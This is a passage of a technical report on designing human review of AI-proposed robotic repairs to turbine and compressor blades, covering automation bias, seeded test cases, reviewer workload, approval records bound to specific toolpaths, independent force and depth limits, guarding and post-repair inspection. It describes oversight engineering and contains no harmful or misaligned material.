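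Explanations can also increase trust without improving decisions. In *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025), people checked an AI's assessment of whether two medical images lined up. Accuracy, weighted to reflect how often the AI was right, was 68% with explanations and 71% without. Participants still rated the version with explanations higher for trust and helpfulness.

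An explanation may be more useful if the reviewer can check it against the image. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* studied people reading chest X-rays with AI advice. When the advice was wrong, checkable explanations led them to look back and forth between the AI's output and the X-ray more often, and made them less likely to accept the advice without checking it. There was weaker evidence that they rejected wrong advice more often.

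For a repair robot, these results suggest showing the reviewer the raw image first and letting them switch on the highlight afterwards. A second view under different lighting also helps distinguish a nick from a reflection, which usually moves with the light. A depth measurement is better still, since a stain has almost no depth. The reviewer also needs a way to report a defect outside the marked area. Otherwise, a reviewer who correctly stops the robot from grinding sound metal may leave the real nick in the blade.

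### Accepting a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with AI ratings of how suspicious each one looked, and deliberately made 12 of the 40 ratings wrong. Wrong ratings cut the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so experience gave only partial protection.

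Advice from a person can have the same effect. The same paper describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice significantly reduced accuracy under either label.

Not every study has found automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the answer. This suggests that people check more carefully when the result matters to them, which is encouraging for blade repair. But it doesn't explain the mammogram result, because those readers were experts working with familiar material.

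The effort it takes to disagree with the AI also affects whether reviewers correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. If approving a repair takes one tap and refusing it opens a form, approval is the easier choice even for a reviewer who has doubts.

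If a manufacturer requires a reason only for refusals, it adds work to the answer that protects the part. It could instead ask for a short reason for either answer. For example, the reviewer could mark the deepest point of the damage before approving a blend, or pick "no damage here" before refusing one. Marking the point also makes the reviewer look at the blade.

Another remedy is to have reviewers enter their own label before they see the AI's, so they can't copy it. If the two labels differ, the software can send the case to someone else. Neither the chocolate experiments nor the Siemens study measures the benefit of judging first, because the AI's answer came before the image in the chocolate experiments and the Siemens workers saw the score with the image. Judging first also takes longer. An extra ten seconds on each of the 293 proposed repairs in the earlier example would add almost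 50 minutes to the review. A manufacturer could have reviewers judge first for every blade and for a random sample of paint repairs.

### Errors that reviewers rarely see

As an AI improves, its reviewers see fewer errors, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that Wolfe and colleagues found searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The problem also affects radiologists and airport security officers, and training does not remove it.

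*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how, when targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image, decide sooner that nothing is there, and become less willing to report a target.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed blade repairs are wrong. A reviewer who missed 7% of the errors would let through fewer than one on average, while one who missed 30% would let through three. These experiments asked people to search for objects rather than check an AI's labels, so the exact rates may differ.

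The effect is hard to correct. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried. Making people answer more slowly did not help, nor did having two people search together or adding other, more common targets. The only remedy that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into long stretches when targets were rare, but it also increased false alarms.

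A manufacturer could copy the bursts with seeded defects, which are cases with a known answer that look like ordinary work. A reviewer might begin each shift with 20 proposed repairs, half of them wrong, and be told the right answer after each one. At 20 seconds each, this would take less than seven minutes. The extra false alarms would be acceptable on blades, because a wrongly refused repair leads to a second look.

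Scattering a few seeded cases, called catch trials, through the day is a less promising way to keep people alert. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that catch trials did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the problem of missing rare targets as particularly stubborn.

Scattered cases can still measure how many errors a reviewer lets through. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 66% to 90%. The set should include false calls, misnamed defects and badly placed toolpaths, because a reviewer may be good at spotting one and poor at another. If reviewers examine the whole part, the set should also include defects the AI has not flagged. The software must block the repair on every seeded case, even if the reviewer approves it,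 and keep these cases out of the parts' repair histories.

### Tired reviewers and long queues

Reviewers also get worse over a session. Mou and colleagues cite radiologists whose performance declined between early and late morning. Time limits add to the strain. Of the 56 workers who began the Siemens test, six failed to finish 200 images in 35 minutes, or about ten seconds per image.

A manufacturer can use seeded cases to set its own workload limit by comparing the catch rate in the first and last hours of a session. It would need about 200 seeded cases in each period to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80%. It could collect these faster by pooling results from several reviewers. A minimum viewing time is weaker protection, since answering more slowly did not help the searchers in Wolfe's experiments.

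The limit also has to hold when the line is busy. Suppose a reviewer works 50 minutes of each hour and spends 20 seconds on each case, completing 150 reviews an hour. If 250 proposals arrive in that hour, either 100 must wait or the time for each falls to 12 seconds. The software should keep the extra cases in the queue and call another reviewer, because displaying a growing backlog without calling for help gives the reviewer a reason to hurry.

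### Two reviewers for a repair that nobody can undo

A manufacturer can require two approvals for a repair that removes metal from a blade. If each reviewer misses 30% of wrong repairs and their errors are independent, 9% will get past both. But if both find the same cases difficult, the second might miss 60% of the errors that got past the first, and 18% would get past both.

The second reviewer should not see the first one's answer. In Wolfe's experiments, the pairs who searched together did no better than individuals, and Gaube's results suggest that a colleague's wrong answer can mislead a reviewer as easily as an AI's.

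Requiring a second approval also adds review costs and blocks more good repairs. With the blade figures from the earlier cost rule and a 95% chance that the proposed repair is right, a second reviewer would cut the expected cost from 88.80 to about 50 if the two reviewers' errors were independent, or to about 72 if they overlapped as described. If the chance were 99%, a second reviewer would raise the expected cost from about 29 to about 32, even with independent errors. On these figures, a second review lowers the expected cost for the blades on which the AI is least certain. It would be justified more often where a mistake costs more, such as near a blade's root.

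### An approval screen for a nicked blade

Suppose the AI finds a mark on the leading edge of a first-stage compressor blade and proposes to blend it. As in the earlier example from the Army manual, the mark is 1.32 mm deep, which is over the limit for a nick but not for a dent. A useful approval screen would show the reviewer the following information.

| Information | Example | Error it can reveal |
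|---|---|---|
| Part and location | Serial number, blade 14, leading edge, outer third | Wrong blade or wrong zone |
| Raw images | Two views under different lighting, with no overlay | A reflection or dirt mistaken for damage, or damage elsewhere |
| Measured depth | 1.32 mm, give or take 0.05 mm | A measurement too uncertain to settle the matter |
| Limits | Nick 1.27 mm, dent 1.40 mm | A limit that belongs to another type or zone |
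| Possible types | Nick 0.70, dent 0.25, scratch 0.05 | A misnamed defect |
| Metal to remove | Outline and depth of the blend, next to earlier blends | A cut that is too deep or uses up the allowance |
| Toolpath | Path drawn on a current image of the blade | A tool aimed at the wrong spot |

In this example, the measured depth exceeds the nick limit by 0.05 mm, which is the accuracy quoted for the scanner in the trial by Alatorre and colleagues. The defect type is also uncertain. A reviewer whose screen displayed only "nick, over limit" would see neither problem.

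The reviewer then needs four options, with none selected in advance:

- **Approve** allows the displayed repair and no other.
- **Change** lets the reviewer correct the type, outline or depth. The software then makes a new plan, which needs its own approval.
- **Refuse** stops the repair and sets the blade aside for a decision. It must not release the blade, because a bad repair plan does not mean that the blade is sound.
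- **Ask for more data** orders another scan or a closer view.

The fourth option is the right one here, but people will guess unless it is easy to use. *Admittance-Based Surface Alignment for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Visual Inspection* (Banerjee, Acton and Chen, 2026) describes a robot arm that helps an inspector take a closer look. A depth camera measures the angle of the nearby surface, and the software keeps the camera square to it while the inspector steers. This takes over four of the six directions of movement the inspector would otherwise have to control. In tests, the camera ended up within 0.4° of perpendicular on average. That figure measures only alignment, so a manufacturer would still need to test whether inspectors make better decisions with such an arm.

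In *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) propose a similar screen after two years of work with companies in the car, aerospace and coatings industries. It puts the image or scan in the centre, with the AI's prediction and its uncertainty alongside, and lets the inspector correct the label and add notes. When a prediction is uncertain, they suggest showing similar past cases that the AI and inspectors have already labelled. This could help a newer inspector tell nicks from dents, although a wrong label on an old case would mislead them. Oppermann and colleagues have not yet tested the design.

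The software should also save what the reviewer saw. *Automated Visual Inspection* (Klein, 2026) recommends recording the image, the AI's result and confidence, the highlighted region, the reviewer's decision, any corrected label or comment, and the final disposition. Klein works for Zetamotion, which supplies inspection software, but the list is sensible for any system. For a blade, the record should also include the measurement, the limits shown on the screen and the planned cut. Without them, nobody could later tell whether the reviewer had ignored a warning or never received one.

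### When a correction changes the detector

A reviewer's answer can also change how the detector treats later parts. Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026), in *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, describe a method that does this immediately, without retraining. It works with the PatchCore detector as follows:

1. The software divides each image into 784 patches and describes each patch with 1,536 numbers.
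2. It stores a small share of the patches from sound parts in a memory bank.
3. For each patch in a new image, it calculates the average distance to the nine most similar patches in the bank. The largest of these averages is the image's anomaly score.
4. It flags the image if the score reaches a threshold, which it sets so that about 10% of known sound images score higher.
5. If a reviewer labels a flagged image as normal, the software adds patches from it to the bank. Similar images then get lower scores.
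6. If a reviewer finds a missed defect, the software removes the five stored patches nearest to the suspicious one, which should give similar defects higher scores.

Abbas and colleagues tested the method on the 15 product and material categories in MVTec AD, using images not used in the corrections. It worked best when the bank began with only ten defect-free images, as it might on a new production line. Corrections then significantly improved detection in 12 categories and harmed none. For metal nuts, AUROC rose from 0.677 to 0.927, above the 0.900 of an uncorrected bank built from the full training set. For screws, it rose from 0.467 to 0.671, still far below the full bank's 0.870.

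On banks that already had full training sets, adding every patch made detection significantly worse in four categories. The researchers therefore added a novelty gate, which admits only patches that differ enough from those already stored. With the gate, four categories improved by about 0.05 to 0.10 and only one, metal grid, became significantly worse.

In a separate test on toothbrushes, correcting only missed defects did not improve the detector. Its average AUROC fell slightly, from 0.826 to 0.814. The stored patches nearest to a missed defect also represent normal surfaces, so removing them can make sound parts look suspicious. A reviewer who reports a missed nick should therefore not assume the detector will find the next one.

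All the reviewers in these tests were simulated and always right. A real reviewer who labelled a nick as normal could add up to 784 patches from that image to the bank. That is less than 7% of a bank near its limit of 12,000 patches. But a bank built from ten images starts with 78 patches, so one mistake could add ten times that many.

Most of the added patches would show sound metal. But the novelty gate would do little to keep out the patches that show the nick, because they are probably the ones least like the rest of the bank. Similar nicks would then get lower scores, and any that fell below the threshold would never reach a reviewer. In the earlier example, the reviewer wrongly rejected 19 of the 95 real defects that the AI had flagged. If every rejection also edited the bank, patches from all 19 could enter it as examples of normal material.

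The damage can be hard to see. In the categories where corrections made the detector worse on new images, it still improved on the images used for the corrections. Anyone who looked only at those results would conclude that the method was working.

A manufacturer can prevent much of this by letting a refusal stop the robot at once but holding the correction until a second inspector has confirmed it. Engineers should then test the edited bank on images not used for corrections, including known nicks, before it goes into use. They should also keep the previous version, because the removal step offers no reliable way to undo a bad correction. Klein similarly argues that learning from reviewers should be reversible. Releasing corrections in batches also means restarting the audit count less often.

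### When a person in the loop is a safeguard

Manufacturers may accept a weaker AI because a person checks its work. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes such a decision at the Silverline kitchen-appliance factory in Turkey. A robot arm moves a camera over each kitchen hood, and an AI checks the images for defects in the glass and metal. The AI was about 85% accurate, and most of its errors came from flagging backlit button icons on white hoods as defects. The team considered this acceptable for the pilot because an operator visually checks every region the AI flags.

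With the system, a quality check took 61 seconds instead of 82, the station needed one operator instead of three, and operators reported significantly lower mental demand. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the product 82% less often. In interviews, several said they felt less engaged and were cautious about leaving quality decisions to the AI. The published results do not include the share of the AI's errors that operators caught.

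People who once searched the whole hood now look at it far less. This is partly the purpose of the system, but it also makes them less likely to notice a defect that the AI misses. The 85% figure does not separate the two kinds of error, so readers cannot tell from it how many defects would be caught only if a person also searched the hood.

The experiments by Senoner and colleagues show that adding a person can help or harm. The radiologists examined every X-ray, including those the AI had passed, and found 90.4% of those with lesions, while the AI found only 71.4%. At Siemens, workers also examined every image, but those who had only the AI's score missed more defects and rejected more good boards than the AI did alone.

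A manufacturer can run the same comparison on its own parts by giving reviewers cases with known answers, under normal time pressure, and comparing their final decisions with the AI's. The approval is a safeguard only if the reviewers prevent more harm than they cause. Otherwise, it adds a delay and a named approver to the record without making the part safer.

If a robot grinds a sound blade, the record identifies the person who approved the repair, and it is easy to blame them. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, explains that proving automation bias affected an outcome usually takes evidence from many decisions. It suggests that experts could examine what the reviewers had learned about automation bias and check the time stamps of their decisions for signs of inattention.

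Time stamps can mislead unless investigators also know the working conditions. If a reviewer approved 293 repairs in ten minutes, or about one every two seconds, the reviewer may have been careless, or a manager may have allowed only ten minutes for the whole batch. The record should include the length of the queue, the time allowed, what the screen displayed, how often the reviewer had caught seeded errors and what happened when people refused repairs. If managers routinely overturned refusals to keep the line moving, the reviewer had little real power to stop the robot.

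## Tying the approval to the robot's movement and checking the repair

When a reviewer taps "Approve", the software has to limit that approval to one repair on one part. Otherwise the robot could repair the next blade in the fixture under the same approval, or follow a toolpath that the planner changed after the reviewer saw it.

### What the approval covers

Banks face a similar problem with online payments. Under *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the code that authorises a payment must be specific to the amount and the payee, and changing either one invalidates the code.

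Factories already use work permits in much the same way for dangerous jobs such as welding near fuel. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes a permit in *Why are permit to work systems important?* as a formal statement of exactly what work is to be done and when. If the work changes, only the authorised originator may amend or cancel the permit, according to SafeContractor's *Guidance Note 12*.

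A robot needs an equally specific record. Suppose a second scan of the blade shown on the approval screen confirms a nick 1.32 mm deep, and the reviewer approves a blend. The record might look like this, though the figures are invented.

| Field | Example | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Part | Serial number, read from the blade itself | Grinding the next blade in the fixture |
| Image | Fingerprint and time of the scan | Acting on a scan the reviewer never saw |
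| Model version | Classifier 3.2, planner 1.8 | Applying an old approval to a new model's output |
| Defect position | 62.0 mm from the root, on the leading edge | Moving the repair to another spot |
| Toolpath | Fingerprint of the path, plus the tool and abrasive | Running a path that someone edited later |
| Depth | Target 1.40 mm, limit 1.50 mm | Removing too much metal |
| Force | Limit 10 N | Pressing too hard |
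| Approver | Name and authority for this zone | Approval by someone without that authority |
| Expiry | 30 minutes, one use | Acting after conditions have changed |

Changing any of these fields voids the approval, and the reviewer has to look again. The model version is one of these fields, so engineers should install updates when no approvals are waiting.

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software calculates from a file. Moving a single point in the toolpath produces a different code, so the robot's controller can detect a change by recalculating the fingerprint and comparing it with the approved one. The approval software should also sign the record with a secret key that the planning software does not have, so that a faulty planner cannot approve its own plan.

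The manufacturer has to decide what identifies a part. The EBA, the EU's banking regulator, notes that the payment rule does not specify how to identify the payee, and gives an account number as one option. The job number is a poor identifier for a blade because it stays the same if someone loads the wrong blade.

An approval should work only once. A force-controlled sander removes more material every time it runs the same path, so an accidental second run could double the depth. The approval's expiry time should reflect how long the part is likely to stay as the reviewer saw it. Work permits also state how long they are valid, and continuing past that time requires another signature (Healthy Working Lives, *Permit to work*). If the expiry time is too short, approvals will expire unused and reviewers will have to repeat them. Repeating 10% of the 293 approvals in the earlier example, at 20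 seconds each, would take about ten minutes.

For car paint, one approval could cover all the repairs on a body. The payment rule similarly allows one code to cover a batch of payments, tied to the total amount and the payees. For sanding, the record would need a separate depth limit for each speck, because with only a total, the robot could use the allowance for three specks on one of them. Adding a fourth speck would void the approval.

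### From approval to contact

The controller then works through a fixed sequence before and during the repair.

```
record = approve(part, image, models, defect, toolpath, limits, expiry)

if the record is altered, used or expired: no motion
re-locate the part with a fixed camera and read its serial number
if the part is wrong or has moved beyond tolerance: no motion
fit the toolpath to the part's measured position and simulate it
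if the tool would collide or leave the approved area: no motion
mark the record as used
enable the tool once the guards are closed and the operator starts it

repeat:
    make contact and run one pass
    monitor force, position, connection and guards
    if a repair check fails: lift the tool, stop, void the record
    if a guard opens: safety stop, void the record
    measure the part when the removal plan requires it
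    if the target depth is reached: finish and send to inspection
    if another pass could break a limit: stop and ask a person
```

A timeout never counts as approval. If the approval expires, the connection drops or the part moves before contact, the robot stays still. It also shouldn't start a pass that it can't finish before the approval expires.

A spinning wheel that stops travelling during a pass keeps cutting in one place and can damage the blade, so the controller should lift the tool away before stopping it. But if someone is in danger, the robot must make an emergency stop in whatever way is safest for them, even if that ruins the blade.

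The controller has to make these decisions locally, since a lost connection would also block a stop command. Suppose the operator's station sends a signal every 100 milliseconds and the controller reacts after missing three. A tool moving at 50 mm per second would travel 15 mm in those 300 milliseconds. Depth, force and position limits therefore have to work without the connection.

The part will rarely be in exactly the same place as before, so the comparison needs a tolerance. Because the record stores the path in coordinates fixed to the blade, the controller can correct for a small shift without changing the approved cut. It should also check rotation, since even a small turn shifts the far end of the blade. A large shift should void the approval even if the software could correct for it, because a clamp may have slipped.

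Re-locating the part matters in practice. In *Sequential evaluation of a robotic dry-bone resection system using virtual model control*, a robot cut a square into a block of synthetic bone. After the researchers stabilised the set-up, calibrated positions and registered the block's location, the average performance score improved from 11.7 to 4.0 on a 12-point scale where lower is better. They made only a few cuts, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

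Some robots follow a moving part instead of stopping. *Real-time intraoperative motion-following robotic assistance improves efficiency and accuracy* describes a knee-surgery robot that tracks markers on the patient's bones and continuously adjusts the cutting tool. A factory could use this method to compensate for small vibrations, but the robot would still need to stop if the camera lost the markers. PES Wind describes a vendor's simpler system for wind turbines, which holds the blade stationary while robotic tools work on it.

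### Limits on depth, force and position

Some limits should apply regardless of the classifier's output or what the reviewer approves. The basic ones are a maximum depth, a maximum force and zones the tool may not enter.

Force alone does not determine depth. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFin3D*, simulate grinding with a version of Preston's law:

removal speed = k × (p − p₀), or zero if p is below p₀

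Here p is the contact pressure, p₀ is the pressure below which the wheel removes nothing, and k depends on the tool, the material and the wheel's speed. Depth also depends on how long the wheel stays in place, so even light pressure can cut too deep if applied for too long.

Pressure also rises as the contact area shrinks. Suppose a wheel presses on a flat surface at twice the threshold pressure. On a thin edge with a quarter of the contact area, the same force would produce eight times the threshold pressure, and metal would come off seven times as fast. A force limit that is safe on the face of a blade may be too high at its edge.

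Simulation can't replace measuring the part. Wen and colleagues tuned their simulator on a first grinding pass, then compared its predictions with the metal removed from a real workpiece. After two passes, the simulator predicted a removal of 216.1 mm³, but the wheel had removed 294.8 mm³, or 36% more. For sanding, the simulator predicted 11.2% more bare surface than the real sander exposed after two passes. The tests covered very few workpieces. For now, a simulated toolpath is better evidence that the tool will avoid a collision than that it will stop at the right depth.

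Removing metal in small passes gives the controller a chance to correct such errors. It need not measure after every pass. It can calculate how many passes are safe before the next measurement:

measured depth + (passes × greatest plausible depth per pass) + measurement error ≤ depth limit

For the 1.50 mm limit, suppose each pass should remove 0.032 mm but might remove 36% more, and the scanner is accurate to 0.05 mm. The robot could make one pass and measure to confirm that the cut is in the right place, then make 32 more before measuring again. If the passes had removed the planned amount, it could make nine more, measure, then make two more and measure a last time, reaching 1.41 mm. At 30 seconds each, the four measurements would take two minutes, instead of the 22 needed to measure after each of the 44 passes.

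Surgeons use a similar method with knee implants. In *Individualized alignment in total knee arthroplasty using image-based robotic assistance*, the surgeon makes the planned cuts, checks them with the navigation system, and can recut the bone in steps of 1 mm or half a degree if the knee is unbalanced.

Surgical tools also show how to enforce a forbidden zone. The handheld cutter in *A novel handheld robotic-assisted system for unicompartmental knee arthroplasty* can either pull its spinning tip back behind a guard when the surgeon moves outside the planned area or slow the tip until it stops at the boundary. A grinding robot could similarly retract its wheel near a blade's root.

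A forbidden zone protects only the structures included in its map. *Pitfalls with the MAKO Robotic-Arm-Assisted Total Knee Arthroplasty* warns that the MAKO system enforces a strict cutting boundary but has no information about the soft tissue around the bone. Surgeons must therefore watch the patient as well as the screen. On an engine, the map would have to include neighbouring blades and previous blends.

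The forbidden zone can also be in the wrong place. If the camera misjudges the blade's position by 8.7 mm, as in the earlier example of a half-degree error, the software shifts the toolpath and the forbidden zone together. The tool could then enter the real zone even though every software check passes. A second position sensor or a mechanical stop on the fixture protects against this.

### Why the limits belong in a separate controller

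If the same software classifies the defect, plans the repair and enforces the limits, one fault can make all three fail. A separate controller for the limits can be much simpler. It has to track where the tool is, how hard it is pressing and how much metal it has removed, but it doesn't have to recognize a nick. Engineers can test it thoroughly and leave it unchanged when they update the AI.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) traces this arrangement, long used in control engineering, to the Simplex architecture, in which a highly assured controller can override a more capable but less verified one. *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control* (2025) applies the idea to wheeled robots. If a disturbance pushes performance below a set level, a safety layer switches from the neural network to a conventional controller. A grinding robot has an easier fallback because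 it can lift the tool and wait.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, likewise advises operators of critical infrastructure to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. It warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment. It also recommends checking AI output against other sensors and keeping a way to return to manual control or conventional automation.

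The controller's independence depends on what it checks. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) lists criteria for using large AI models in factories, including a gate that allows an action only when confidence exceeds a threshold. If that confidence comes from the classifier, the gate will allow actions based on wrong labels that the classifier gave with high confidence. Checking measured force and depth provides better protection because these measurements don't depend on the label.

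The controller should be able to refuse or shorten an approved repair, but never extend it. It should also store the absolute limits from the repair manual, so that if a planner requests 15 mm instead of 1.5 mm, the robot does not move. An approval record can set a lower limit for one blade. Only an authorised engineer whose identity the system has verified should be able to change the stored limits.

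An approval requirement enforced by the controller is also harder to bypass than a paper procedure. HSE's *Permit to Work Systems* describes how an employee knowingly ignored the permit system to help an operator. Nobody had assessed the breathing line, and the operator inhaled nitrogen instead of air.

### Why an approval button does not protect people

The person who approves a repair may be in another room and unable to see whether a technician is reaching into the cell, so separate equipment is needed to protect people. Guards keep them away from the moving arm, and a light curtain signals a stop when someone breaks its beams. A person working near the robot holds an enabling device, a switch that must stay in its middle position. Releasing it or squeezing it hard stops the robot. An emergency stop lets anyone nearby halt the robot.

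Robots injure people often enough to justify these precautions. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counts 369 reported accidents that injured operators in Korea between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing. Experienced workers are also at risk. *Novel Robotic Arm Working-Area AI Protection System* describes an operator with 15 years' experience in die-casting who died in 1984 after becoming trapped between the back of a robot and a steel safety bar. The operator had completed a week of robotics training three weeks earlier. Approving the robot's task would not have prevented this accident.

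AI is another reason for guards. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) examines models that turn images and instructions directly into robot movements, and warns that a misread instruction could send a robot arm into a worker's space. Safeguards against this have to work even when both the AI and the reviewer are wrong.

These protections can be combined. In the chin surgery described in *Preliminary clinical experience of robot-assisted surgery in treatment with genioplasty*, the surgeon confirms the drill's position, and the arm locks. A foot switch can cut off the instrument's movement. If a reading exceeds its threshold, the arm stops and returns to a safe position. The surgeon can also trigger an emergency stop at any time.

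In a repair cell, the approval should therefore make the robot ready without starting it. Someone who can see the cell then checks that it is clear and starts the movement.

### RoboGrind and newer systems

*RoboGrind* (Alt, Stöckl and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that covers most of this sequence. The system was built to refurbish fibreglass wind-turbine blades and uses a lightweight robot arm with a disc sander.

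The process begins with a laser scan. The software then finds defects by geometry instead of machine learning. It fits a line to the points in each scanned strip and flags points that deviate too far from it. A second filter removes isolated points that are probably scanning errors. This method needs no training data and can find dents, bumps, scratches and rough areas, but it doesn't determine whether they need repair.

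The operator then talks to the system, which asks for the task and any details missing from its database, such as the blade's material. If the system can't interpret an answer, it discards it and repeats the step. It could still mishear a number as another plausible one, such as "fifty" as "fifteen", so the operator should see the values on a screen before approving them.

The planner slices the scanned surface with parallel planes and joins the slices into one back-and-forth path. The operator watches a simulation of the robot following this path. After this check, the software converts the program into robot code, and a controller adjusts the arm's position to maintain the chosen force. The operator can decide whether to make another pass.

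In the laboratory, the researchers scanned blade sections that contained 96 detectable defects. RoboGrind found 69, missed 27 and marked seven places where there was no defect. Some failures occurred because the laser could not measure dark or dirty surfaces. An operator who checked only the marked places would not have seen the 27 missed defects.

The planned paths were close to the surface, with an average error of about 0.35 mm, but only 83 of 120 sanding attempts succeeded. The other 37 exceeded the robot's force and torque limits because the workpiece vibrated. Successful runs also had sharp peaks in force.

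| Force setting | Successful runs | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 N | 40 | 1.47 N | 9.74 N |
| 10 N | 26 | 1.84 N | 7.17 N |
| 20 N | 17 | 2.10 N | 5.52 N |

A sander set to press with 5 N can't press with less than zero, so an error of 9.74 N almost certainly means the force peaked at nearly 15 N. A force limit of 10 N would have stopped that run. Manufacturers should measure such peaks before setting a limit, since frequent stops tempt people to raise it. If a peak could damage the part, clamping the part more firmly or changing the tool would be better than raising the limit.

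A completed run isn't necessarily a good repair. Alt and colleagues report surface results for four of their best combinations of settings. Three made the filled surface smoother, but one raised its roughness from about 123 to 162 micrometres.

On a complete blade at a surface-treatment company, the scanner and planner performed about as well as in the laboratory. Noise in the scan sometimes made the sander's angle change slightly but suddenly, which the researchers say a filter would prevent. The finish was good enough for the application.

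RoboGrind gives the operator a real chance to stop a bad program, but the approval covers the whole program, and Alt and colleagues do not describe a record that ties the approval to each defect. To use the system on compressor blades, a manufacturer would have to add that record, a check that the part had not moved, and measurement between passes.

Newer systems divide the work differently. In the drilling task in *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026), the operator selects the target and brings the tool roughly into place. The robot aligns itself and drills, then the operator withdraws the tool. A depth camera measures how far the drill has gone, independently of the command. Willibald and colleagues' sanding interface lets the user mark the area by guiding the robot's arm over it by hand. Tecnalia's *A robotic system revolutionises the repair of wind blades*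 (2026) describes an arm, operated from the ground, that applies and cures ready-made reinforcement patches.

Other systems leave out the operator, as in the fully autonomous polishing that *Robot Learning on Discrete Surfaces* (2026) demonstrates. The software reconstructs the surface from depth-camera data and generates the motion in 1 to 10 seconds, so a 20-second review would take longer than the planning. The robot used a soft sponge, so a mistake would have done little harm. With an abrasive disc, the same process would need the limits described above, and on a costly part it would also need human approval.

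### Inspecting the repaired part

After the repair, someone must check that the defect is gone, that the robot removed no more material than approved, and that it caused no new damage. Running the original classifier again is a weak test, because if a reflection hid part of a nick the first time, it may do so again under the same light. Grinding also changes the metal's appearance, so the new image may be unlike anything in the training data.

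As with two reviewers, a second check catches more if it fails on different cases from the first. If the classifier uses photographs, the obvious second check is a depth measurement. The laser inspection system of Cao and colleagues, for example, compares a part with its design model. Scanning the whole repaired area would be safer than letting the system stop early, because its generative model may not have learned what an unusual blend looks like.

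Sandia Lab News (2019) describes a robotic crawler that uses ultrasound to find damage inside wind-turbine blades, including impact damage that leaves no visible mark. On metal blades, inspectors can use a penetrant dye, which seeps into surface cracks and makes them easier to see.

An AI can help with the final inspection if the manufacturer measures how much unsanded surface it misses. Wen and colleagues trained a model to find areas that a sander had missed. Training on simulated images improved its overlap score from 77.2% to 84.5%, but the share of unsanded pixels it missed rose from 2.7% to 8.3%. Adding real images cut that share to 1.2%. A manufacturer that looked only at the overlap score would have chosen the simulation-trained model over the original, even though it missed about three times as much unsanded surface.

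### Who releases the part and what to record

Ideally, different people should approve the repair and release the blade, because an approver who made a mistake may look for evidence that the repair was justified. The releasing inspector needs the original images as well as the final measurements, because a blend can be perfectly shaped even if the blade never had a nick.

Work permits are a model for this step too. Healthy Working Lives recommends that both parties sign when the work is complete and the equipment is handed back. HSE lists failure to hand over plant in a safe condition among the ways a permit system can contribute to a major accident. For a repair cell, the robot's "finished" signal should send the blade to inspection, and only the inspector's signature should release it.

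The log should show what the robot did beside what the reviewer approved. For the nicked blade, the comparison might be as follows.

| | Approved | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 62.0 mm from the root | 62.2 mm |
| Depth removed | 1.40 mm, limit 1.50 mm | 1.41 mm, give or take 0.05 mm |
| Highest force | Limit 10 N | 8.6 N |
| Passes | 44 | 44 |
| Start of repair | Before 14:30 | 14:12 |

The repair record should also include any stops and their causes, the sensor and method used for the final inspection, and the inspector's name and decision. CISA recommends giving the AI its own identity in the logs, separate from those of people and other machines, so that investigators can tell who or what issued a command. At the factory that Ünal and colleagues studied, staff test the robot's electrical safety and mechanical condition before it runs autonomously, and store the results with the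 production data. A repair shop could also test its guards and force sensor before each autonomous run and store the results with the repair record.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) says that an audit of AI agents should be able to detect, among other problems, a mismatch between the approved action and the executed one. It proposes storing fingerprints of important records on a blockchain so that any later change is visible. For a factory, a log server that the repair team cannot edit may be enough. Neither method ensures that the original entry is accurate, since a badly calibrated depth sensor would record a false reading without any tampering.

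If the inspector finds part of the nick still there, a second repair needs a new scan, a new limit and a new approval, because the first approval covered only one repair and the blade now has less metal.

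## What the rules require

Some of these practices are already law. US nuclear and airline regulators have long required someone other than the worker to inspect safety-related work, and certification schemes determine who may interpret a test. Newer European laws cover robots and AI directly, but they mostly address the safety of people around the machine. They largely leave it to the manufacturer to ensure that the robot repairs the right part.

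### Inspection rules older than AI

In US nuclear regulation, a "hold point" is a point in a job past which work cannot continue without the consent of a designated representative. Criterion X of Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, the federal rules for licensing reactors, requires the job's documents to identify any mandatory hold points. It also requires that work affecting quality be inspected by people who did not do that work.

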